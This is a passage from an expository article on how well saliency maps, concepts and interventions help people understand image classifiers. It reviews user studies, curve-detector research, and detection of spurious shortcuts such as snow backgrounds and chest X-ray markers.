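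CRAFT didn't help with the foxes, which suggests that the missing "what" isn't the only problem. Perhaps crops of two foxes' ears look as alike as the ears themselves, so seeing the pattern doesn't tell people which property matters. Or the network may separate the foxes partly by patterns that people can't see, in which case no set of crops would be enough. The scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

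People also struggled with similar-looking categories in an earlier study. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) found that heatmaps helped people classify images no more than seeing the most similar training photographs did. On dog breeds, people working with an AI system and its heatmaps did worse than the system alone.

### The right place and the wrong rule

With photographs, it is hard to tell how much people learn from a map, because people can guess a good deal from what they know about animals. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by using line charts that meant nothing to their 200 participants. Each chart was a random line with one extra peak or valley added. A simulated classifier answered "A" for an added peak and "B" for an added valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size arose by chance, so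 people needed the highlighted region to know which one determined the answer. The highlight showed where the classifier's evidence was, but people had to work out for themselves what that evidence was.

After 20 practice charts with feedback, people who had seen correctly placed highlights predicted 69.0% of the answers correctly on 20 new charts, where guessing would give 50%. Some charts were ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, but the average mainly reflects a split between people. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Everyone's highlights were equally good, so many of the errors came from how people read them.

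The researchers then asked what pattern the classifier used. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the 9 may have known more than they could put into words, since a bump in an abstract chart is hard to describe. Still, a person can evidently predict a classifier well without being able to say correctly what it relies on.

The added bump was 30 points wide, and moving the highlight by only 9 points lowered accuracy to 54.4%. A shift half that size gave 62.5%, which was not clearly different from the result with no shift. With photographs rather than charts, a viewer who knows what dogs look like can partly make up for a misplaced patch. But Grad-CAM's patches are coarse, and a roughly correct patch may be of little use to a viewer without such knowledge.

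### Learning features without learning the classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested 64 people with technical backgrounds on VGG16, a network the researchers had trained to recognise 20 kinds of object. Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. As a guide, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, including false positives and false negatives. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

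People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14.

The maps hardly improved people's predictions, but they had a much larger effect on what people said the network responded to. The researchers sorted the answers into features that a map can mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs and tails, and general attributes, such as background, colour and image quality. With maps, 83.9% of the features people named were of the kind a map can mark, compared with 54.6% without.

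A heatmap doesn't show how much a feature counts, so a reader who knows that the network responds to a horse's legs still can't tell whether it will miss a horse standing in tall grass. Poor lighting or low contrast may also decide the outcome, but a heatmap can't show either because it only highlights regions of the image. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps may even lead people to neglect such attributes. Heatmaps for animals that the network had missed were almost useless, because they highlighted too little for a viewer to see what was lacking.

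Participants greatly overestimated the network's accuracy, with or without maps. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs the researchers had chosen. Participants predicted its successes with 79.4% accuracy but did worse than chance on its errors, at 46.9% for false alarms and 36.7% for missed animals. The researchers caution against reading much into these separate figures because the photographs included no cases in which the network correctly found nothing.

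### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this optimism more closely, with 950 participants in 19 small studies. It compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be interpretable. One of these, BagNet, collects evidence from small patches of the image and draws a heatmap for each category. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs.

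In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct answer. The answers had no names, so people couldn't choose just by recognising the object. The table gives the results for photographs of birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer picked from four, network correct | Right answer picked from four, network wrong |
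|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Across the studies, which also included ImageNet photographs, people accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The explanations may not have caused it, since no group judged the predictions without them, and Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants overrated their network even when they had no maps. It is safer to conclude that the explanations did not remove a trust that people may already have had.

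People picked the right answer from four only about 40% of the time overall, compared with 25% for guessing. When they saw Grad-CAM maps of wrong predictions, they picked it 26.4% of the time, but a faithful map of a wrong prediction need not reveal the right answer. A fairer question about the network is which of the four answers it chose. People who saw Grad-CAM maps of the same wrong predictions identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time.

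BagNet's result is more troubling because it shows that people can fail to find the answer in an explanation that fully contains it. BagNet adds up the values in each category's heatmap and predicts the category with the highest total, so its heatmaps are faithful by design. To find its choice, people just had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. They did so only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the maps for its four leading categories looked much alike.

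### Prototypes that don't look alike

ProtoPNet's explanations take the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a bird seen in training". The version Kim and colleagues used has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a tree of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular patch is present. Both formats seem easy to follow, but only if the patches the network scores as similar also look similar to the reader.

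For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings were practically unrelated to the network's, with a correlation of 0.06. People and ProtoPNet may agree to some extent, but the test was too small to tell. Negative correlations indicate agreement here, and the two rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), but those are the p-values that correlations of this size give when only ten ranks are compared.

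Participants had little trouble with the tree format, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly. But when they had to find the first step they disagreed with in a real ProtoTree explanation, they did no better than chance at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

As with metamers, a network can treat two patches of feathers as equivalent even when people see no similarity between them. Even if a network is designed to reason in steps that people can follow, they may misunderstand what each step computes.

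### How a reader settles on the wrong property

A reader can reach an unsupported conclusion through steps that each seem reasonable. In an example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, a network correctly labelled a photograph "train", and the heatmap marked some lines below the train. A reader recognises the lines as rails and concludes that the network detects trains by their rails. But the reader supplied the idea of rails, and the heatmap would look the same if the network responded to any long, parallel lines.

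In another photograph, the network wrongly detected a train, and the map marked edges near the bottom that looked somewhat like rails. This error favours the broader description, because the network responded to lines that were not rails. But a reader who already believes the network relies on rails will count the error as support, since the network seems to have mistaken the edges for rails. Because that explanation fits both photographs, the reader has little reason to test it on a photograph of a staircase, which has similar lines but no rails.

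Different experiments support different parts of this sequence. Maps drew people's attention to features inside the marked region. In Baer and colleagues' study, nine of the participants who predicted accurately named the wrong property after looking at the right place. People in Kim and colleagues' studies often accepted a wrong prediction when they saw only one explanation. None of these experiments followed the same readers through all the steps, so the full sequence is inferred from separate results.

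People can predict the network correctly and still hold such a mistaken belief. Most photographs of trains contain both rails and parallel lines, so someone who thinks the network relies on rails will make the same predictions as someone who thinks it relies on parallel lines. The husky task has the same limitation, because its photographs mostly contrasted snow with grass. Grad-CAM's 1.34 shows that people had learned to use the background, but not that they knew whether the network relied on snow or on paleness.

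### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not changed this picture much, but they show more clearly how little we can learn from people's own judgement of an explanation. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 computing graduates heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Participants saw three photographs of a category with their maps, then judged which of six more photographs ResNet50 would classify correctly.

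Readers of Grad-CAM maps did best but were still wrong 37% of the time, compared with about 39% for Guided Backpropagation and 40% for LIME. Only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven automated quality measures, so the measures again failed to identify the maps that people learned most from. Every group saw maps, so the study doesn't show whether any of them was better than no map.

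In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people shown correct highlights agreed that they understood how the classifier worked. When the highlight was off by 30% or 45% of its width, predictions fell almost to chance, but 40% and 37% still agreed. Kim and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding a little after seeing their scores. Similarly, in the readability tests, people were most confident about the model whose elements they located worst. Confidence can still be somewhat informative, since readers in *Keeping Parts Honest* averaged 2.95 out of 4 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong.

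Ratings are still popular because they are easy to collect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that how a heatmap is drawn affects whether people think it matches an object, so such ratings may partly reflect the drawing.

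Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 24 people's ratings of 20 explainers. The raters generally preferred heatmaps to explanations based on named concepts. In the earlier wolf classifier study, CRAFT's concepts were more useful than any heatmap for predicting the classifier's output. The two studies used different concept explanations, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the explanations people prefer are clearly not always the most useful.

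Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to imitate the ratings and used it to choose the best-rated explanation for each image. The program learned from raters' judgments of whether an explanation matched how they would explain the category. If a classifier relies on snow, this procedure could therefore favour a map that highlights the animal over one that highlights the snow.

### Whether experts read better

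Most of these participants were lay people, and a developer or a radiologist might do better. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider expertise in machine learning, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would involve experts in the subject of the images.

Knowing about networks seems to help people read explanations somewhat. In an experiment from *CRAFT*, people saw five image crops, four of which shared a concept, and had to pick the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and others 61%, while guessing would give 20%. But technically trained participants in a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, and computing graduates in one by Kares and colleagues, still predicted the networks' behavior poorly. The two researchers who took their own occlusion test in 2021 did only slightly better than the public.

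Knowledge of the images is a different kind of expertise, and most of the evidence on it comes from medicine. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 lung scans without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster, but they already knew the scans by the time they saw the maps. A map that marks a tumour also shows what the network found, so the radiologists may have benefited from a second opinion rather than from an explanation of it.

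A better comparison is between AI advice with an explanation and similar advice without one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that heatmap-type explanations tended to improve clinicians' opinion of a system but had less clear effects on their decisions. Explanations based on examples or concepts had better results in several studies.

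Experts are willing to contradict a heatmap. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers who interpret X-rays disagreed with the system's heatmaps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly only 22.2% of the time. Radiographers know which regions can't show the disease, so they are better at noticing that something is wrong than lay readers, who may accept any plausible region. But they still can't tell from the heatmap whether the network relied on the wrong region or the heatmap is inaccurate.

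Expert knowledge can also make a familiar explanation too persuasive. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared three types of explanation for a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Radiologists most trusted the type that followed clinical reasoning. The second type let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not judge the logic behind the overall classification. The third exposed errors in the system's overall decisions, but radiologists found it abstract and of little use.

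These medical studies mostly measure diagnoses and attitudes. Ud Din and colleagues list understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference as outcomes, but not the ability to predict the network's output on a new scan. Radiologists may well be better at this prediction than lay readers, but a more accurate diagnosis isn't evidence that they are, because they can reach the right diagnosis without knowing what the network relied on.

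## Testing a hypothesis about what the model relies on

People who study a classifier's heatmaps, synthetic images and labels often form a belief about the classifier that fits everything they have seen, but other explanations may fit just as well. Confirming a hypothesis requires a test that it would probably fail if it were false. The heatmap of the husky is not such a test for reliance on snow, because it is equally consistent with reliance on brightness.

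Before testing a hypothesis, researchers write it down with its rivals, for example that the network relies on snow, on any bright background, or on the animal itself. They find a situation in which these hypotheses predict different outputs and record the predictions. Then they intervene, deliberately changing the image, the network or the training data to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Finally, they repeat the intervention on new photographs, because a hypothesis is bound to fit the photograph that suggested it. Recording the predictions in advance prevents the mistake of the reader who took a false alarm on rail-like edges as further evidence that the network detects rails.

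### The husky case in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a map and an intervention should each change someone's mind. If $H_1, H_2, \dots$ are the rival hypotheses and $E$ is the new evidence, then

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

Suppose the classifier has labelled a husky in snow "wolf". The numbers here are invented. Before seeing any explanation, a researcher assigns a probability of 0.3 to the classifier relying on snow, 0.3 to it relying on brightness, and 0.4 to it relying on the animal. The heatmap then highlights the background. The researcher thinks the probability of this result was 0.8 if the classifier relies on either snow or brightness, and 0.1 if it relies on the animal.

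The numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for snow, 0.24 for brightness and 0.04 for the animal. The total is 0.52, so snow rises to 0.24/0.52 = 0.46.

The researcher next replaces the snow with equally bright sand. If the classifier relies on snow, the label has a 0.9 probability of flipping to "husky". If it relies on brightness or the animal, neither of which has changed, that probability is 0.1. Suppose the label flips.

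| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of this heatmap | After the heatmap | Chance of a flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Brightness | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The animal | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The heatmap nearly eliminated the animal hypothesis, and the edit distinguished between the remaining two, snow and brightness. More heatmaps like the first could not have done this, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. If the label had not flipped, the probability of brightness would have risen to 0.78 and that of snow would have fallen to 0.09, so the edit was a real test of the snow hypothesis.

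The edit would have raised snow to 0.79 even without the heatmap, but without the heatmap the researcher might not have thought of editing the background. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using feature visualization for exploration, not confirmation.

The 0.89 depends on the list being complete. Sand is also yellower and grainier than snow, so the label would be just as likely to flip if the classifier relied on any smooth, bluish-white surface. If half of snow's initial 0.3 were assigned to that hypothesis, each would end at 0.44. Telling them apart would take another edit, such as putting the husky on a smooth, bluish-white sheet.

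### Interventions and their flaws

The calculation also assumes that the edit changes only what the researcher meant to change. Suppose clumsy editing flips the label half the time even when the classifier relies on brightness or the animal. A flip then raises the probability that the classifier relies on snow to only 0.61. Repeating the edit on more photographs doesn't solve this, because the same tool will probably introduce the same error each time.

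Occlusion, the simplest intervention, covers the snow with a grey rectangle. A classifier trained on photographs without such rectangles may respond to the rectangle's edges or behave erratically. Covering an equally large area elsewhere is a useful control. If that changes the label as often, hiding the snow is not the reason the label changes.

Realistic edits avoid the rectangle but often change several things at once. A program that turns snow into sand may also warm the light on the husky's fur and remove the blue from its shadows. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) reports that current image editors keep changes more local than older tools did. Researchers can also check the edited image before showing it to the network. *CPathOGen* (2026), which generates images of stained tissue to probe pathology models, requires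 that the requested change be recoverable from the generated image. This catches failed edits, but a successful edit can still make unwanted changes. For the husky, a good control would be to have the same program replace the snow with different snow, to see whether the program's editing alone flips the label.

Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and remove a direction from one of the network's layers. *Why Fake?* (2026), for example, adds or removes concepts to see whether a deepfake detector's decision flips. But other units may compensate for the removal. Suppose two units both detect snow, each with an activation of 6, and the next layer uses the maximum of the two. Removing either one leaves the maximum at 6, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

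Superposition creates the opposite problem, since a change in the prediction may be due to patterns that the researcher didn't mean to touch. In the earlier toy case, five patterns shared two units, with their directions 72° apart. Removing one pattern's direction also shortens the other four, and the two at 144° from it keep only sin 144° ≈ 0.59 of their length.

Researchers who plant a cue in the training images know what the network relies on. This makes planted cues the best way to test explainers, but they don't show what an existing network has learned. A planted cue may also be easier to find than a natural one.

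Retraining tests a hypothesis by changing the training data. Suppose the wolf classifier's makers added photographs of huskies on snow and wolves on grass to the training set, and the retrained network no longer relied on the background. They could conclude that the original network had learned to use the background from its training photographs. But the retrained network may differ from the original in other ways too, so retraining is better for showing where a dependence came from than for showing whether a particular network has it.

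### Curve detectors

The claim that ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves is among the most thoroughly tested claims about features in a convolutional network. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) divides it into narrower claims. Each unit should respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and not to something that accompanies them. It should also have no important second function. Together, the ten units should cover all orientations.

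Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the program rewarded variety. Since a unit's maximum is little guide to its other values, the researchers also studied one unit over its whole range. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The labels matched the activations well, and images that strongly activated the unit were reliably curves.

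However, the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by how much they added to the unit's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. When they visualized what had activated the unit in the "unrelated" images, they found faint curves in many of them. This explanation may well be right, but a test can hardly fail if any mismatch can be counted as a labelling error.

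Drawn images leave less room for such excuses, because the researchers know exactly what is in them. Some simple drawings of curves raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The units also responded partly to straight edges, which suggested the rival hypothesis that they respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles and then a series of shapes between an angle and a curve. The units responded more strongly to rounder shapes, although rounding the corner should have made little difference under the rival hypothesis.

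The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore describes what the units generally do but doesn't predict every response.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors. Four involve showing images to the units: synthetic images, photographs, drawings, and photographs that the researchers gradually rotate, so that one unit responds less as the next responds more. The other three come from the network's weights. A curve unit has positive weights, arranged along a curve, from earlier units that detect a matching curve at each point. It has negative weights for curves in the opposite direction. The units that use its output detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights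 by hand to implement the algorithm they believed they had found.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that these hand-built units respond much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, the original circuit had around 50,000 parameters, and inserting the hand-coded units into the network mostly recovered its performance. This is strong evidence because someone who had misunderstood the algorithm would be unlikely to write weights that work. Two algorithms can give similar responses, so this doesn't by itself prove that the network uses the same algorithm, but the weights of the original units support that claim.

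### Whether the method reaches deeper features

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They argue that most units would need less work, because the basics of a family of units are usually clear at a glance. But the experiments on how well people read such pictures suggest that first impressions are less reliable than this, at least for people without the researchers' experience.

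Olah and colleagues say that all seven lines of evidence also work, with some changes, for high-low frequency detectors. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which may help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers did not expect such units and were confused by them at first. The method can therefore work for patterns nobody expected, as long as people can describe them once they find them.

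Hypotheses about units that detect objects are harder to test. Researchers can test a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads facing in any direction by using a 3D model to render heads from different angles, but Olah and colleagues concede that some of their approaches take much more effort for features like this. Even stating the hypothesis can be difficult. In the layer after the curve detectors, one unit appeared to detect curves that face upwards, but it also had confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues say that whether to call such a unit a shape detector or an object detector is a matter of judgement.

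Polysemantic units are harder to test. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Dictionary elements may help, and Gorton used them to find curve detectors that no single unit represents. Most of the seven lines of evidence are unavailable for features that people can't describe, because nobody can draw the pattern or sort photographs by it.

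The curve experiments show what ten units respond to and how the next layer uses them, but even complete success wouldn't show that any particular prediction relies on curves. Olah and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually break down claims about a whole model into claims about small circuits like the curve circuit. These claims are easy to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

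### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All the tests so far began with a hypothesis, but an engineer who checks a network before a hospital uses it may not have one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues to test whether explanations would alert such an engineer. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

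The researchers checked by intervention that each network had learned its cue. They took images that the network did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction changed to that class:

$$\text{score}=P\big(f(\text{image with cue})=j\;\big|\;f(\text{image})\neq j\big).$$

If adding the tag changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 hand X-rays, the score would be 0.9. A network counted as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1.

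They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The results below are for hand X-rays and the tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
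| Normal network shown the tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps for images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps of networks that ignored the tag (second row) also resembled the ideal map, only somewhat less than those in the first row. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

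The third row represents an engineer whose test images happen to contain no tags. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. But by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did look different for three of the four methods. The engineer could still infer little from the maps, because separately trained networks can differ for other reasons and the engineer would have no normal network to compare with.

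The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model, and some had been told about possible cues. When a classifier relied on a cue, people who had not been told gave it a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so the explanations raised doubts but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been told, only users of TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV scores concepts by name, so it suits someone who already knows what to look for.

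Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret, and they replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks. It was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

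The second classifier did even better on images that belonged to the cue's class but lacked the cue, at 84% to 90%. Heatmaps can therefore contain signs of a shortcut even when the cue isn't in the picture, but Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see these signs. This doesn't yet help the engineer, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks that the researchers already knew to be normal or faulty, and no such collection exists for a cue that nobody suspects.

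### Chest X-rays

Testing a network on data from another source can expose a shortcut even if no one has identified it beforehand. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined such tests with explanations and interventions. They trained convolutional networks in the same way as several recently published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in publications and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut.

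The area under the curve was 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half the advantage over chance (0.5). When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, the area fell from 0.995 to 0.70, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

A drop like this could have causes other than shortcuts, so the researchers tested other explanations. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler models did no better. The two collections might also have defined a positive case differently. Most of the positive X-rays in the first collection came from publications and probably showed visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels were based on laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs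 of COVID-19. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, though these tests did not show which shortcuts the networks used.

The candidate features came from heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs, markers and borders all at once, and the classifiers' predictions reliably changed too. This showed that the classifiers relied on at least one of the things that changed, but not which.

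In the more specific marker experiment, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and swapped random patches of the same size as a control. For the positive image, the new marker lowered the network's log odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, significantly more than the random patches did (p ≈ 0.001). The odds fell by a factor of about 280, but the network still gave the patient a nearly 99% probability of COVID-19. The network therefore depended on the marker, but swapping the marker alone would not have changed this diagnosis.

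The swap also doesn't show whether the marker's shape or its brightness mattered. A hospital doesn't need to know which, because no property of the marker should affect the diagnosis.

Good results at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front. If more men than women tested positive everywhere, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at every hospital. The researchers therefore think that part of the 0.76 may come from shortcuts, and that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is less certain than the marker result, since no experiment removed all the shortcuts and measured the remaining performance.

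### Checking maps against noise

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, used noise to test whether heatmaps show what a network relies on. They added lateral inhibition to several small networks, using a fixed rule based on the cellular automaton Game of Life to strengthen or weaken each unit's output according to the activity around it. They made gradient maps for handwritten digits, then replaced some of the pixels with random noise and measured how often the network still classified the digit correctly. The table compares a convolutional network with and without lateral inhibition. "Distant background" means pixels at least three away from the digit.

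| Measurement | Without lateral inhibition | With lateral inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gradient map on the distant background | 13% | 1% |
| Accuracy with noise on the distant background | 86.2% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy with noise on the digit | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy with noise on as many background pixels | 67.0% | 96.3% |

For the network with lateral inhibition, the map matches the results of the intervention. Almost none of the map lies on the distant background, where adding noise does not harm the network's performance. Adding noise to the digit harms it a great deal.

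Cohen and Gilmore warn against relying on the maps alone, because a gradient shows how sensitive a network is to a pixel, not how much it relies on it. Some of the gradient's concentration on the digit comes from the fixed rule, and some was there before training. With lateral inhibition, the average digit pixel had about 8 times as much gradient as the average background pixel before training and about 13 times as much after. Without lateral inhibition, the ratio fell from about 12 to about 3.

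They also tested a fully connected network with lateral inhibition. Its maps favoured the digit too, but its accuracy fell to 79.8% with noise on the background and only to 85.3% with noise on the digit. When the researchers blocked the part of the gradient that came directly from the rule, almost nothing was left. The map had therefore shown a property of the rule, not what the network had learned to use. Someone who saw only the maps would have drawn the same conclusion about both networks and been wrong about this one.

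The noise test also has a flaw, because digits on a black background never come with patches of noise. If noise in some area makes no difference, the network probably doesn't need what is normally there. If accuracy falls, the network may have relied on the area, or the noise may have activated units that are usually inactive. The 86.2% therefore shows that background noise disturbs the ordinary network, but not that the network uses the black background to recognise clean digits.

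### Depending on something nobody can name

An intervention can establish that a network depends on a feature even if nobody can say what the feature is. In the earlier invented example, a dictionary element responds to a faint grain in fur. Suppose a researcher who has never seen the grain sets the element's activation to zero in 200 new photographs of huskies, and the label changes in 150 of them. Removing other directions of similar strength changes the label in only 10. The researcher can conclude that the network depends on whatever the element represents.

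The same approach works on images. For example, smoothing the fur too slightly for people to notice could change the label, while smoothing the background by the same amount does not. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled photographs actually relied on patterns that have no names. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not limit such experiments, because it applies only to certain heatmaps.

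Even after learning that the dependence exists, the network's owner can check whether a new camera preserves the grain only by running the network on pictures from that camera. The owner also doesn't know whether the dependence is a fault, because the grain could be a real property of husky fur or could come from the camera that took most of the husky photographs. In a hospital, a radiologist couldn't judge whether such a pattern had anything to do with the disease.

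The hypothesis that the network depends on a given element is also narrow. It predicts what will happen if someone removes the element, but not how the network will label a husky on sand. To predict what the network will do in new situations, researchers need some description of the pattern, though not necessarily one that people can check by eye. They could remove fine detail of one size at a time and record when the label changes. If only detail with a spacing of about three pixels matters, they can predict that the classifier will fail on images from a camera that blurs detail of that size, and then test it with such a camera.
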